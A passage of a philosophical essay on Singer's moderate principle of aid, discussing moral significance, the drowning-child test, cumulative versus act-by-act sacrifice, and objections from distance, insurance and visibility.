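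Robson uses two cases to argue that this would be a mistake. Oxford University could sell its colleges and libraries to rich private bidders, move its students into plain office blocks and spend the profit on saving thousands of lives. The Catholic Church could sell Michelangelo's *Pietà*, a sculpture of Mary holding the body of Jesus, for the same purpose. Each would give up mainly aesthetic, cultural, historical or religious value, not moral value, so Robson thinks Singer's argument would require both sales. He finds it far from obvious that they are morally required, even with so many lives at stake.

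Robson therefore amends Singer's strong principle to say that we ought to prevent something bad if we can do so without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance "or overridingly high nonmoral value". He thinks this would let people keep substantial retirement savings, which he takes to have both moral and nonmoral value. It would still forbid hoarding money for a lavish retirement or building up an enormous car collection while many people live in extreme poverty.

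Whether the moderate principle needs a similar amendment depends on what "morally" means in it. Singer's explanation of the strong principle suggests an answer. He says there that the sacrifice must not be comparably important "from the moral point of view", and many kinds of thing can be important in that way, including beauty if it makes people's lives better. In Robson's own cases, the colleges and the sculpture would go to private buyers rather than be destroyed. The loss would fall on the students and visitors who could no longer enjoy them, and anyone whose moral outlook includes concern for people's lives has to take that loss into account.

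Robson allows that protecting nonmoral value can sometimes be morally valuable, but replies that Oxford's sacrifice would remain chiefly nonmoral. This may be a good reply for the strong principle, under which the moral part of the loss would have to be comparable to thousands of deaths. But the moderate principle exempts Oxford if the moral part is significant on its own, however large the nonmoral part may be. When millions of people lose access to something they treasure, the moral loss is plausibly significant. An amendment would matter only for beauty that nobody will ever enjoy, such as a painting in a vault that will never be opened, and only to someone who thinks such beauty is worth preserving instead of saving a life.

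The word "overridingly" also causes trouble. If it means "great enough to override the duty to help", the amended principle requires us to help unless something overrides that duty, but doesn't specify what does. Mitchell reports that Arthur made a similar complaint in 1981, that stretching the strong principle to cover people's rights over what they own would reduce it to an "almost empty platitude" that we should prevent bad things unless we have an adequate moral reason not to. The moderate principle faces the same danger, because the more kinds of good a reader counts as morally significant, the easier the principle is to accept and the less it requires.

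Personal style is a harder case than the *Pietà*, because the benefit goes mainly to the person who must decide whether to give it up. Some people express themselves through what they wear, and the philosopher Richard Miller defends certain luxuries partly on this ground. On the importance reading, the significance of a loss depends on how large a part the thing plays in the person's life, whether or not the loss is aesthetic. Someone to whom dressing well is important can probably do it with second-hand clothes, so by giving up designer labels she loses only what the labels add. Style could therefore be morally significant even though most of the money people spend on it adds very little to their style.

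### Would you let a child drown rather than give this up?

Singer's critics and defenders both need a way to tell sincere claims of importance from convenient ones. The study guide *Peter Singer's 'Famine, Affluence, and Morality'* suggests testing such claims with Singer's example of a child drowning in a pond. Someone who thinks designer clothes are a vital part of his identity may change his mind when asked whether he would rather watch a child drown than give them up.

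The test makes it harder to exaggerate how important a purchase is. In a shop, nobody who would suffer from the purchase is present, so the buyer can call the clothes important without losing self-respect. At the pond, he has to say that they are important enough to justify letting a particular child die. Few people would say that about a suit or a concert ticket, but many would say it about the use of their legs. The question should be whether letting the child drown would be permissible, not what the person would actually do, since a coward might refuse a rescue he ought to attempt and a hero might attempt one that nobody could demand.

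But the test can go wrong by counting too much as insignificant. In *The Life You Can Save*, Singer retells the philosopher Peter Unger's story of Bob, who has put most of his savings into a rare Bugatti that he cannot insure. A runaway train is heading towards a child. Bob can throw a switch to divert the train, but it will then destroy the car and, with it, his hope of a comfortable retirement. He does not throw it. Singer reports that people almost always judge that he acted badly.

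Bob's financial security in old age is morally significant, even if he ought to give it up to save a child's life. Losing most of one's savings shortly before retirement is a serious loss on any ordinary view. So a thing isn't morally insignificant just because we ought to sacrifice it to save a child. A better explanation of why Bob ought to give up his savings is that the child's life is far more important, and people who condemn him are making that comparison.

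The logic also has a gap, because the moderate principle leaves open what people owe when the sacrifice is significant. Someone may have a duty to give up his savings to save a child even though the savings are significant. The test can measure significance only if we assume that people never have a duty to make a significant sacrifice, and Singer certainly did not believe that.

The study guide shifts from an absolute judgment to a comparative one. It says that the cost of an expensive suit is "insignificant compared to the child's life", but the moderate principle depends only on whether the cost is morally significant in itself. The difference hardly matters for a suit, but it matters for larger costs, because almost any loss looks small compared with a death. Suppose that, on the invented scale from the first section, a child's death is 100, Bob's loss is 30 and costs become morally significant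 at 5. The moderate principle then does not require Bob to throw the switch. It would do so only if the threshold were above 30.

We would then have to apply the higher threshold to every very bad harm. Singer's book includes another of Unger's stories, in which a driver can save an injured hiker's leg by taking him to hospital, but will get blood on the car's expensively restored leather seats. Most people think the driver ought to do it. Suppose that the leg is worth 60, and that the driver would instead have to give up his retirement savings, again worth 30. With the threshold raised to suit Bob's case, the principle requires this sacrifice too, and many people who condemn Bob would hesitate to condemn a driver who refused. To match their judgments, we would have to lower the threshold when the harm is a lost leg and raise it when the harm is a death. But the strong principle differs from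 the moderate one in having a limit that varies with the harm.

Whether this leads back to the strong principle depends on how much people must give up at the pond. Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland argue in *How Much for the Child?* (2012) that people are ordinarily required to bear only a moderate cost to save a child who is dying right in front of them. If they are right, people who condemn Bob are asking too much of him, and the drowning-child test would not require people to give up something as important as a career. The test would still compare the loss with the harm, but it could require only losses much less important than the harm.

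The test is therefore useful for checking excuses, but it doesn't measure moral significance well. A person who says that designer clothes excuse him from saving a life has to accept that they would also excuse him at the pond, or drop the excuse. This argument doesn't need a definition of "morally significant", but it does rely on judgments about a single child and a single sacrifice. Mitchell objects to building a way of life out of such "snap-shot" comparisons, because the desperate need will almost always win when we consider it in isolation. Any one concert is clearly less important than a child's life, so a person who makes this comparison every time will never go to a concert.

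## Do many small sacrifices add up to a significant one?

Most people never meet a drowning child, but anyone with money to spare can help someone in desperate need on any day. A long series of gifts may leave the giver without a home, a career or the chance to raise children, even if no single gift requires giving up anything that matters. The moderate principle does not require anyone to sacrifice anything morally significant, but Singer did not say whether that limit applies to each sacrifice separately or to all of them together.

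On the act-by-act reading, we judge each sacrifice alone, while on the cumulative reading we judge it together with the sacrifices the person has already made. The philosopher Garrett Cullity calls these the iterative and aggregative approaches. The two can give very different results. In an example from *Peter Singer's 'Famine, Affluence, and Morality'*, giving up one second of life seems trivial, but someone who did it often enough would have no life left.

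Singer's wording slightly favours the act-by-act reading, because the principle concerns what we sacrifice "thereby", meaning by preventing this particular harm. *The Life You Can Save* supports that reading more explicitly. It says that a donor who has just saved a child for $200 should not celebrate with champagne or even a film, because that money could go towards saving another child. The donor must keep giving until giving more would mean sacrificing something nearly as important as a child's life. By contrast, Singer's 1972 remark that it might be significantly bad to make a family as poor as refugees is a judgment about the total sacrifice, because no single gift would make them that poor.

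### A worked example

In an invented example, a woman spends $60,000 a year, and her welfare is the natural logarithm of her yearly spending. Equal percentage cuts in spending reduce welfare by equal amounts, so losing $600 hurts her as much as losing $60 would hurt someone who spends $6,000. A 1 percent cut reduces welfare by about 0.01. Suppose that a loss of 0.01 or more is morally significant, and that every gift she can make, however small, would prevent something very bad.

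Her first $100 gift lowers her welfare by ln(60,000) − ln(59,900), or about 0.0017, so on the act-by-act reading she ought to make it. Each later gift lowers it slightly more, because she is poorer, but none lowers it by 0.01, the amount that counts as significant, until her spending has fallen to about $10,000. By then she has made 500 gifts and lost about 1.8 in welfare, some 180 times that amount. If she gives $10 at a time, she has to continue until she is living on about $1,000 a year. If each gift would be $1,000, she need not give at all, because even the first would lower her welfare by 0.017.

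On the cumulative reading, suppose the limit is a total loss of 0.1 over the year. She reaches it when her spending falls to 60,000 × e^(−0.1), or about $54,290, so she can stop after giving roughly $5,700, or 9.5 percent of her original spending.

| Size of each gift | Total she must give, judging gifts singly | Total she must give, adding losses up |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $0 | $5,000 |
| $500 | $10,000 | $5,500 |
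| $100 | $50,000 | $5,700 |
| $10 | $59,000 | $5,700 |

The differences in the last column come only from rounding to whole gifts. Those in the middle column are a serious problem for the act-by-act reading, because how someone divides her money should not decide whether she owes nothing or nearly everything. On this reading, she is also obliged to make each of 500 gifts of $100, but not a single gift of $50,000 that would do the same good at the same cost.

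Changing the limit does not solve this. If a loss of only 0.001 counted as significant, she would no longer owe any $100 gifts, but she would owe $10 gifts until she was living on $10,000. If we instead set the size of the gift at the amount needed to prevent one very bad thing, what she owes depends on which bad thing we have in mind. At GiveWell's 2016 figure of $3,340 for each life saved, saving one life would mean a loss of 0.057, so she would owe nothing. If the bad thing is five weeks of hunger for one refugee, which £5 could prevent in 1971, she would owe almost everything.

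The cumulative figures also depend on their assumptions. The yearly limit of 0.1 is ten times the limit for a single gift, and if 0.01 were the limit for the whole year, she would owe only about $600. A logarithmic scale sets the same 9.5 percent for a millionaire as for someone living on $10,000, which few people would accept. A realistic judgment would have to consider what each of them would go without.

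### Why would anyone judge sacrifices singly?

Cullity did not think the act-by-act reading was a mistake, though the cumulative reading gives steadier results. In *International Aid and the Scope of Kindness* (1994), he supposes that $D is a sum so large that nobody would have to spend it to save one person's life. Someone who keeps giving to aid agencies will eventually have given away $D, perhaps saving a hundred people, but she can still save a hundred-and-first for much less than $D.

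The woman is now poorer, so a smaller sum may be enough to excuse her from giving. In the invented example, the smallest gift that counts as significant is about $597 when she spends $60,000 and about $299 when she spends $30,000. But if saving the next person costs less than the new sum, it is hard to see why she may refuse. Cullity concluded that she could stop only when saving one more person would cost so much that she could permissibly let a child drown in front of her rather than pay it, and that by then her total sacrifice would "surely be huge".

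Cullity developed the argument in his book *The Moral Demands of Affluence* (2004). A kind person's reason for helping someone is that this person needs help. Having already helped a thousand others doesn't reduce the next person's need, so it seems irrelevant to whether refusing would be unkind. As Jeffrey Brand-Ballard explains in a review of the book, Cullity thought that the usual case for adding up costs involves treating needy people as a single claimant and considering how much we owe to all of them together, even though each of them faces a separate death.

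Singer denied that people are permitted to care more about their own interests than about other people's, but most of his critics believe they are. Cullity (2009), in *Demandingness and Arguments from Presupposition*, points out that small sacrifices can still add up to a large one even if the critics are right. Someone may count her own interests ten or a hundred times as heavily as a stranger's and still agree that she must save a life when the sacrifice is trivial. If there are enough lives to save, repeating that sacrifice will take everything she has.

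The political theorist James Fishkin had described this kind of conflict in *The Limits of Obligation* (1982). He began with a principle of minimal altruism, that we must prevent a great harm when we can do so with only a minor sacrifice. Most people also believe that nobody has a duty to be a hero, and that much of what we do is a matter of free personal choice. These beliefs are compatible when emergencies are rare. When we could help a very large number of people, the minor sacrifices add up to a heroic one, and the duty to help covers nearly every choice we make. Showing that these beliefs conflict does not settle which of them to give up. Someone who accepts the moderate principle can avoid the conflict by applying "morally significant" to the total sacrifice, but still has to answer Cullity's question about the hundred-and-first person.

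### Lisa and the ponds

Travis Timmerman's *Sometimes there is nothing wrong with letting a child drown* (2015) argued that Singer's example misleads us because it leaves out the rescuer's past and future. Readers agree that she must ruin $200 worth of clothes to save the drowning child, but they assume that she has not been doing this every week and will not have to do it again tomorrow.

Timmerman's own case adds the missing history. Hackers are taking $200 from Lisa's bank account every five minutes, and she can stop them only by going to the bank in person. The bank will not refund her, and it will seize her belongings if her account is emptied. On the way she finds hundreds of shallow ponds, each with a small child drowning in it. Saving each child takes her about five minutes, nobody else is there to help, and all the remaining children will drown once she enters the bank. The same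 thing happens every day for the rest of her life.

Rescuing costs Lisa $2,400 an hour, and saving a hundred children would take more than eight hours and cost $20,000. Timmerman argues against Singer's later principle, which requires any sacrifice that is not "nearly as important" as the harm. It would require Lisa to give up her house, her car, her books and her art, and never replace them, because each day's earnings could save more children. Timmerman thinks that under common-sense morality, she may go to the bank early at least once in, say, eighty years, perhaps so that she can see a play. A play isn't nearly as important as a child's life, so if she may go even once, the principle is false.

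Whether the case also counts against the moderate principle depends on how we read the principle. On the any-weight reading, Lisa may go to the play, since her enjoyment counts for something. On the own-standards reading, whether she may go depends on what she thinks of plays. If a loss has to be weighty to count, and we judge each loss alone, neither an evening at the theatre nor $200 is significant, so Lisa must stay at the ponds until she has hardly any money left for tickets. Timmerman's objection therefore applies to this version of the moderate principle almost as strongly as to Singer's later principle. It does not apply to the cumulative reading, since a lifetime of such losses is plainly significant.

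The cumulative reading may require too little of Lisa, though. If she spends $60,000 a year and the limit is a yearly loss of 0.1, she reaches it after 28 rescues, which take less than two and a half hours. She could then ignore the ponds for the rest of the year while hundreds of children drowned every day. Timmerman's argument does not depend on how many children Lisa must save. He is inclined to think the number is very large, though well below what Singer's principle requires. Anyone who agrees should either set the limit much higher than 0.1 or hold that Lisa has duties beyond the moderate principle.

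Timmerman considers the reply that we should not trust our intuitions about so strange a case. He answers that Singer relied on intuition too, so if we distrust our judgment about Lisa, we must also distrust our judgment about the single child. But an intuition about one child could be reliable even if intuitions about an endless number of children are not. Daniel Koltonski, in *But I've Got My Own Life to Live*, cites Unger's suggestion that when a great many people need help and we cannot see them, we slip into "futility thinking" and feel excused because we cannot save them all. Lisa can see the children, so the suggestion does not fit her case exactly, but the thought that more children will drown tomorrow whatever she does may still affect how we judge her. Even so, people may have good reason to share the intuition, since Lisa has only one life and saving the children would take up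 all of it.

### What are rescued lives for?

Cullity made the case for the act-by-act approach but eventually rejected it, because he thought it conflicts with the duties it starts from. His argument begins with the claim that your interest in something cannot by itself give me a duty to help you get it if it would be wrong for you to have it. If you are cold, for example, you have an interest in getting a warm coat. But if the coat belongs to someone else and it would be wrong for you to take it, your interest in having it can't require me to get it for you.

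Cullity then considers what we think we must help people with. It would be wrong of me not to bother to pass on a message that would reunite you with a dear friend, or a fact that would help you with a lifelong project, if I could easily do so. He thinks the same may be true if you would only miss a flight without my help. I have these duties only if it is permissible for you to spend time on your friends and projects. The same goes for my duty to save your life, since friendships and projects are a large part of what makes your life worth saving. If you may pursue them, then I may too.

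If I judge each evening with a friend separately, however, hardly any is worth more than a life. The act-by-act approach would therefore forbid me these evenings, even though I must save other people so that they can enjoy such things. Cullity concludes that we cannot derive this demand by repeatedly applying ordinary duties to help, and that we should consider our sacrifices together. On his view, a person may stop helping once her total sacrifice is large enough that other people could have a duty to help her avoid it.

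This gives the cumulative reading a reason for its limit other than the giver's convenience. It also suggests a loose test of significance. If I can have a duty to save a stranger from missing a flight, quite small losses might count as significant, but Cullity surely did not mean that a person may stop giving once the total cost equals a missed flight. *Requirement* (2004), a chapter of his book, describes the resulting view as "not puritanical" but still demanding. It allows some kinds of personal spending and rules out others.

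Cullity admits that his argument shows only that we can't produce an extreme duty by repeating small ones. It doesn't show that our ordinary judgments about helping are correct, so a critic could accept an extreme duty to save lives and give up most everyday duties of kindness. It also doesn't show that morality never requires great sacrifices. Parents must not abandon a child because caring for it has become exhausting, and a person may have to keep a promise that has turned out to be a great burden.

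Koltonski rejects the claim about interests on which the argument depends. Suppose you are about to ruin your suit by wading in after a drowning man, but I am standing nearby and could save him easily. If I do, you may keep your suit clean. Your interest in the suit gives me a reason to step in, even though it would be wrong for you to act on that interest unless I did. In the same way, Koltonski argues, people's interest in having lives of their own can give us a duty to bring about a world with less desperate need, in which they could permissibly lead such lives, but it does not follow that they may lead them now.

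Brand-Ballard has a related objection. Cullity's principle seems right when we think of a gangster who wants help with a jammed gun, but the gangster's aim is wrong in itself, whereas wanting to spend time with friends is wrong, if it is wrong at all, only because other people need help more urgently. In Brand-Ballard's analogy, you have dropped a bag of diamonds in a river, and you own some of them but stole the rest. Your interest in your own diamonds still counts in favour of retrieving the bag, even if the theft counts more strongly against it. Likewise, a drowning man's hopes for his friendships count in favour of saving him even if he ought to have been giving more to charity. There is no better use of the next five minutes than saving him, so the duty to save him stands.

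These replies seem to defeat Cullity's claim that the extreme duty undermines itself. Someone who thinks we must keep rescuing people until we have almost nothing left can still explain why friendship matters and why lives are worth saving. But neither reply is a reason to accept that duty, and the oddities in the worked example remain. Koltonski makes the extreme duty easier to believe by asking us to picture Cullity's "nightmare scenario", in which he meets people who need rescuing wherever he goes. Cullity thought he could spend his mornings saving lives and his afternoons living his own life. Koltonski imagines a companion who spends those afternoons learning the violin. He doubts that you would have to help her practise, as you might in ordinary life, when you could be saving someone instead. He thinks we find small duties of kindness obvious only because the people in desperate need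 are out of sight.

Koltonski agrees that people are entitled to lives of their own. When duty takes over someone's life, he says, the fault lies with the institutions that allowed so much need to persist, and they have wronged the rescuer as well as the victims. He compares the rescuer to a twenty-year-old who suddenly becomes the only carer for a disabled sibling. In a place with few public services she may have to give up her education and career, while in Norway the state would provide much of the care. Her society may have wronged her, but she still has to look after her sibling.

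The comparison works less well for the moderate principle than for Singer's stronger principles. The moderate principle excuses anyone who would have to give up something morally significant, and a life of one's own is about as significant as anything can be. Koltonski's argument may show that people have a duty to give that up, but the duty would have to come from a source other than the moderate principle.

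### Over what period should we count the costs?

Someone who adopts the cumulative reading has to decide when to start counting and when to stop. In the worked example, the woman could lose 0.1 in a year, which meant giving about $5,700. If that is her limit for a forty-year working life, she needs to give only about $150 a year. If it is her limit for each month, with a month counting as a twelfth of a year, she must live on about $18,000 a year and give away the remaining $42,000. If it is her limit for each day, she must give away practically everything, as she must on the act-by-act reading.

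A better limit would be a rate, such as a loss of 0.1 a year for as long as she is able to give. The period over which we average would then matter only if her giving varied. Suppose she gives about $10,900 a year for twenty years, losing 0.2 each year. If we average over forty years, she may now stop giving altogether. If we count each calendar year separately, her past giving does not reduce what she must give this year.

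*Peter Singer's 'Famine, Affluence, and Morality'* compares charitable giving to an endless line of ponds and points out that a rescuer who never rested would burn out and save fewer people. Any of Singer's principles therefore allows time for sleep, friends and hobbies, so long as it helps the rescuer do more good in the end. But saving as many lives as possible might still mean never having children and keeping friendships to the minimum needed to stay sane. The guide argues that these losses are clearly significant, so the moderate principle does not demand them if we consider the whole pattern of a person's giving. It adds that cutting back on a hobby, without giving it up, could prevent a number of deaths over several years.

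Whether past rescues excuse a person from the next one is harder to settle. Scott Alexander imagines such a case in *More Drowning Children* (2025), a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. You inherit a cabin downstream of an enormous city, and every hour or so a drowning child floats past. When your own house burns down, you have to live in the cabin for a few months. You decide to save one child a day and not to worry about the others. Five years after moving home, you see a single child drowning in the local river. You are wearing a nice suit and are late for an important meeting, so this rescue would be ten times as great a sacrifice as any at the cabin.

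Alexander thinks most people would excuse you for refusing to save the thirty-seventh child at the cabin, but not for refusing to save the one in your home town. If so, they are not simply adding up everything you have ever done. By the time you met the child at home, you had saved more children, and that rescue was more expensive, so a lifetime total would give you a better excuse there than at the cabin. The act-by-act reading doesn't match their judgments either, because it makes refusing the cheaper rescue, at the cabin, harder to justify.

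A forward-looking version of the cumulative reading fits these judgments better. We could ask what you would sacrifice from now on if you always helped in this kind of situation. At the cabin, always helping would take over your life, while at home you would probably only ever lose one suit and one meeting. This also answers Cullity's question about the hundred-and-first person without denying that his need is as great as anyone else's. You are excused because of what you would have to go on doing, and your past rescues matter only as a sign of how often such need arises. Cullity similarly defended a policy of giving that left room for a person's own projects, and did not claim that past good deeds excuse her from the next one.

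It is hard to say which situations count as the same kind. Suppose someone has already given her yearly limit and then passes a drowning child. If rescuing children at ponds is a habit of its own, she must save the child, because the habit requires almost no sacrifice. If it is part of a wider habit of helping anyone in desperate need, she has reached her limit and could apparently walk past. Singer can't easily separate pond rescues from other help, since he argued that neither distance nor the number of other possible helpers makes any moral difference.

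She can usually avoid the problem by saving the child and giving a little less to charity next year. Her total loss is then no greater, so the rescue requires no significant sacrifice, and saving a life for the price of a suit is cheaper than saving one through any charity. This would not work for Lisa, who has a pond to empty every day. Nor would it work for someone who has already given all that a lifetime limit requires, which is a good reason not to adopt such a limit.

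Alexander suggests that people think less badly of the person who refuses the thirty-seventh child because the rewards of rescuing, such as feeling good and looking like a hero, have worn off by then, rather than because of the sacrifice involved. He prefers this to the explanation that saving every child would ruin your life. He says that demanding 37 rescues a day would seem harsh even if they took only a few hours and left time for everything else you had to do, and that nobody accepts a ruined life as an excuse for neglecting one's own children. But giving up a few hours every day is itself a heavy sacrifice, and Cullity can explain the parents' case because he holds that the duty to one's own children does not come from repeating small duties to strangers.

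Alexander does not think we should live by such reactions, which he regards as rules for looking good to other people. He asks what people would agree to before birth if they did not know whether they would be rich, poor, the rescuer or the child. He thinks they would promise a modest share of their income to a common fund, and would ask whoever was nearest to deal with emergencies that the fund could not reach in time. He thinks nobody would agree to a rule that made the owner of one cabin save a child every hour. The cabin owner's duty would therefore be limited even if each rescue required very little sacrifice, because the fund ought to hire a lifeguard.

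No such fund exists, and Alexander concludes that giving as though it did is virtuous but not obligatory. Under the moderate principle, however, a person who can prevent a death without significant loss, counting everything she gives, must do so even if other people fail to pay their share. She may stop when her losses become significant. For most affluent people, that point would be some way beyond a modest share.

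## Does the drowning child case support the principle?

In 1972, Singer stated his principle before describing the drowning child, which he called "an application of this principle", though many people remember the case as his proof. Readers who already accept the moderate principle learn from the case how to apply it, but it gives those who doubt the principle no new reason to believe it.

In *Rich and Poor* Singer argued in the other direction, from the rescue to the principle, and many teachers present the case that way. Pomona College's *Singer on Famine* (2023), a set of notes for an introductory philosophy course, explains the reasoning. The passer-by obviously must save the child, and the principle best explains why. That gives us a reason to believe the principle, which we can then apply to famine.

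The drowning child case can illustrate the principle or serve as evidence for it, and critics need a different objection to each use. If the case only illustrates the principle, explaining the rescue some other way doesn't challenge the principle, so a critic has to find a case in which it gives the wrong answer. If the case is evidence, a critic needs only a rival principle that requires the rescue but not the donation, because our judgement about the child would fit both principles equally well.

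### Why the pond fits the moderate principle better

The rescuer in Singer's example loses nothing but clean clothes, so our judgement that she must wade in is evidence about very small sacrifices, not about large ones such as losing a finger. The teacher of the Pomona course thinks the case might support something close to the strong principle if readers believed she had to attempt the rescue even at serious risk to her life, but Singer didn't present it that way. The strong principle also entails the moderate one, so no evidence can make the strong principle more likely to be true than the moderate one.

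The teacher also points out that if the rescuer has promised to meet someone for lunch, she is apparently excused under the moderate principle from saving the child, because breaking a promise is morally significant. This follows on the any-weight reading but not on the importance reading, because a missed lunch does little harm. In any case, hardly anyone who agrees to lunch is promising to turn up even if a child is drowning on the way, so a rescuer who misses it does not wrong her friend.

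One case is still a narrow basis for a principle that covers every very bad harm, wherever it happens. The rule "save drowning children when it would only muddy your clothes" fits our judgement about the case just as well. But a serious rival to Singer's principle must also explain why drowning should be treated differently from other harms, and this rule doesn't.

### Does it matter that the child is nearby?

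A student in the Pomona class proposed adding one word to Singer's principle, so that we have to prevent only bad things that happen nearby. The teacher thought this version was at least as good as the original. Singer had argued against such views on the grounds that any principle of impartiality, universalizability or equality forbids us to discriminate against people merely because they are far away. The teacher found this unsatisfactory, and the objection has some force, since a rule that everyone should help whoever is close by is as universal as Singer's. The teacher argued instead that dropping a missile on someone far away is just as bad as shooting someone in the same room. If distance makes no difference to our duties not to harm people, perhaps it makes none to our duties to help them, though the teacher conceded that the two kinds of duty might differ.

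Frances Kamm is the best-known defender of the view that distance can matter. *The new problem of distance in morality* (Kamm, 2012) describes the standard question as whether, other things being equal, we have a stronger duty to help strangers because they are physically near. According to University of Southampton's *Charity Obligations*, a teaching page on her work, she starts from the point of view of a human agent, for whom what is close "looms larger" than what is far away. In her view, morality allows us to act from that point of view, and if we do, we acquire strong duties to the people near us. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Intricate Ethics*, a review of one of her books, reports her claim that anyone who denies that distance matters must give up a range of common intuitions, on which we have more responsibility for victims and threats that are close to us or to devices we control.

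Even if Kamm is right, the moderate principle may still be true. We could have a stronger duty to people nearby and still have some duty to people far away, and the moderate principle requires help only when the helper would lose nothing morally significant. A permission to act from our own point of view could explain why someone may keep her career or her savings while strangers starve. It is harder to see how it could justify buying a coat for its looks, because the coat may not matter much even from her own point of view.

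*Peter Singer's 'Famine, Affluence, and Morality'* replies with a case in which the child is drowning in another country and you can save her by pressing a button, at some financial cost to yourself. Surely you must press it, so your own distance from the child does not remove the duty. A defender of Kamm could answer that the button works a device beside the pond, and that controlling a device close to the victim is a way of being near her. Kamm has even imagined people with arms long enough to reach across India, as David Miller reports in *The Nature and Limits of the Duty of Rescue*. But then nearness no longer depends on where the helper is, and donors seem near too, because they pay workers who live among the children at risk. The defender would have to explain why controlling a machine near the victim counts as being near her, but paying a person there doesn't.

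David Miller grants that distance has no moral importance of its own, but argues that closeness usually brings other factors that matter morally. Normally only someone close by can notice the danger and act in time, so the victim is uniquely vulnerable to that person's decision. The two people also meet, often exchanging words or looks, which would make it appalling to walk away. We also claim a kind of authority over the space around us, which for someone with a stalker can extend as far as she can see him. Miller thinks that people who claim this authority should accept some responsibility for others who come to harm within that space. None of these factors connects a starving person abroad to a particular donor.

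The button removes the meeting and the shared space but keeps the unique vulnerability if nobody else can press it. Miller could therefore accept a duty to press it. He is willing to consider that a drone operator who spots a stranger in danger through a remote camera might have a duty to save her. A button that thousands of people could press would be more like donation, and whether each of them must press it when the others do nothing is a separate dispute.

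Miller also rejects a duty without the nearness condition, which would require anyone who can prevent severe harm with a modest sacrifice to do so. He argues that such a duty could severely restrict people's freedom, whereas few of us are often near someone who needs rescuing. This is a good reason to want a limit, but the moderate principle already has one. On the cumulative reading, it never requires donors to give up anything significant, even in total, so it is unclear what freedom a second limit would protect. Miller's worry has much more force against the act-by-act reading.

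### Is a rescue like an insurance payment?

Sterri and Moen (2020), in *The ethics of emergencies*, compare two ways of saving a child for about $3,000. You could go into a pond and ruin your new clothes, phone and laptop, or you could give the money to the Against Malaria Foundation, which they suppose saves an expected one life per additional $3,000. The cost and expected benefit are the same, yet most people think the rescue is a duty and the gift is optional. Sterri and Moen explain the difference by treating emergency norms as a kind of informal insurance.

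Insurance suits losses that are large, rare and hard to predict. If thieves take one car in a hundred each year and a car costs $10,000, a hundred owners can each pay $100 to replace the stolen one. Insurance doesn't suit dirty cars, because every car gets dirty and owners would take less care if other people paid for the washing. Drowning is more like theft. It is serious and unexpected, only people on the spot can help, and a rescued victim usually recovers at once. Nobody can sign a contract with every possible passer-by, so we rely on a shared norm, and our premium is being willing to rescue others. Someone who walks past the pond is a free rider on a scheme that protects him too. The need for bednets, by contrast, is predictable, anyone with money can meet it, and the poverty behind it remains after the net arrives. Sterri and Moen think institutions usually handle such needs better.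 If every death from poverty called for an emergency response, we could hardly function as friends or parents.

The insurance model explains one judgement that the moderate principle cannot. In a case adapted from Larry Temkin, you are on your way to sell an uninsured Rolex, and the proceeds will save three children from malaria. You see a child drowning and have no time to take off the watch, which the water will ruin. Intuitively, you should dive in. The insurance model supports this, because emergency norms would collapse if people could escape them by saying they were on the way to a charity. The moderate principle doesn't require you to dive in or to sell the watch. Three children will die of malaria if you dive in, and the drowning child will die if you don't, so you would sacrifice something morally significant either way. If you ought to dive in, the moderate principle is not the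 source of that duty.

The moderate principle does better with another of their cases, in which a chief executive with a broken leg asks you to drive him to an important meeting instead of the hospital. Intuitively, you owe him only the trip to the hospital. The principle gives that answer without a theory of insurance, since being stranded with a broken leg is arguably very bad and missing a meeting usually isn't.

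The study guide on Singer's essay contains two objections to the insurance model. First, schemes of mutual benefit leave out people who cannot return the favour, yet surely we have to rescue a drowning paraplegic. Second, the model gives the wrong reason for the rescue. Suppose some robots fear water and care only about collecting paperclips. They free people whose feet are stuck in railway tracks, and in return we fetch the paperclips they drop in puddles. On the insurance model, we would save a drowning child for the same kind of reason that we fetch a paperclip, but we ought to save her for her own sake.

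Sterri and Moen can answer the first objection, because they allow that the norms could rest on what people would agree to without knowing who they would turn out to be. Someone who might turn out to be paralysed would want the scheme to cover paraplegics, but someone who might be born poor in a malarial region would want it to cover malaria too. The remaining reason for excluding poverty is that institutions deal with it better, and that reason is weak where no such institutions exist. In reply to the wrong-reason objection, they accept that concern for the child also counts in favour of the rescue, but deny that it is the main source of the duty.

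The model also doesn't clearly exclude the disaster Singer was writing about. A cyclone and a war had suddenly created the refugees' urgent needs. But there was no rescuer on the spot, nor any real prospect that British donors would one day need the same help from Bengal. Sterri, in *An insurance theory of our pandemic obligations*, extends the idea to pandemics, in which most people never meet those they protect, though it remains essential that everyone is at risk.

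Sterri and Moen allow that we may have strong duties of beneficence, perhaps to donate a substantial portion of our income. They warn only against inferring from our duties in emergencies that we have equally strong duties outside them. This is an objection to arguing that because we must ruin $3,000 worth of belongings to save a drowning child, we must give $3,000 to charity whenever we can. It has less force against a principle that requires only insignificant sacrifices.

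### Does it matter that we can see the child?

A passer-by sees the child struggling, while a donor reads a statistic about people in need. The philosopher Peter Unger argued that how conspicuous a need is affects our reactions but not our duties. Michael Slote disagrees. Chappell (2019) explains in *Overriding Virtue* that Slote judges actions by whether they show a lack of fully developed empathy. Empathy responds more strongly to needs we witness than to needs we know only by description, so Slote concludes that we often have stronger reasons to help the people in front of us.

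In Slote's example, rescuing miners trapped by an accident would use up a budget that could instead pay for safety devices and save more miners in the long run. Slote thinks that anyone who would rather install the devices has too little empathy. Chappell answers that people who didn't know whether they would be among the trapped miners or those at risk in the future would choose the devices, which give each of them a better chance of survival. The moderate principle doesn't depend on who is right. Someone who agrees with Slote about the miners can still think that preventing an unseen death matters more than a new coat. Visibility can't be a condition of the duty to rescue, because a person who learns by telephone that a child is drowning behind the next hedge has to go and help.

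Visibility may matter more to blame than to wrongness. According to the study guide, a person is blameworthy to the extent that he acts from malice or shows an egregious lack of concern for others. Someone who watches a child drown must be nearly indifferent to her, whereas someone who doesn't donate may never have thought hard about the people he could help. Failing to donate could then be just as wrong but much less blameworthy, which would explain why only the passer-by seems monstrous to us. But on this account, a person who has read Singer, pictured the victims vividly and bought the coat anyway should be almost as blameworthy as the passer-by, and many people would hesitate to say so.

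### What if there are too many people to save?

McKinsey (1981), in *Obligations to the Starving*, argues that the pond is the wrong model. Suppose $10 worth of food would save a starving person. If a principle like Singer's obliges me to save that person, it also obliges me to save each of the thousands of others whom $10 would save. I can't afford to save them all, and nobody has a duty to do the impossible. Since I stand in the same relation to each of them, there is no particular person I must save. McKinsey aimed this argument at the strong principle and at John Arthur's replacement for it, but it works equally well against the moderate principle.

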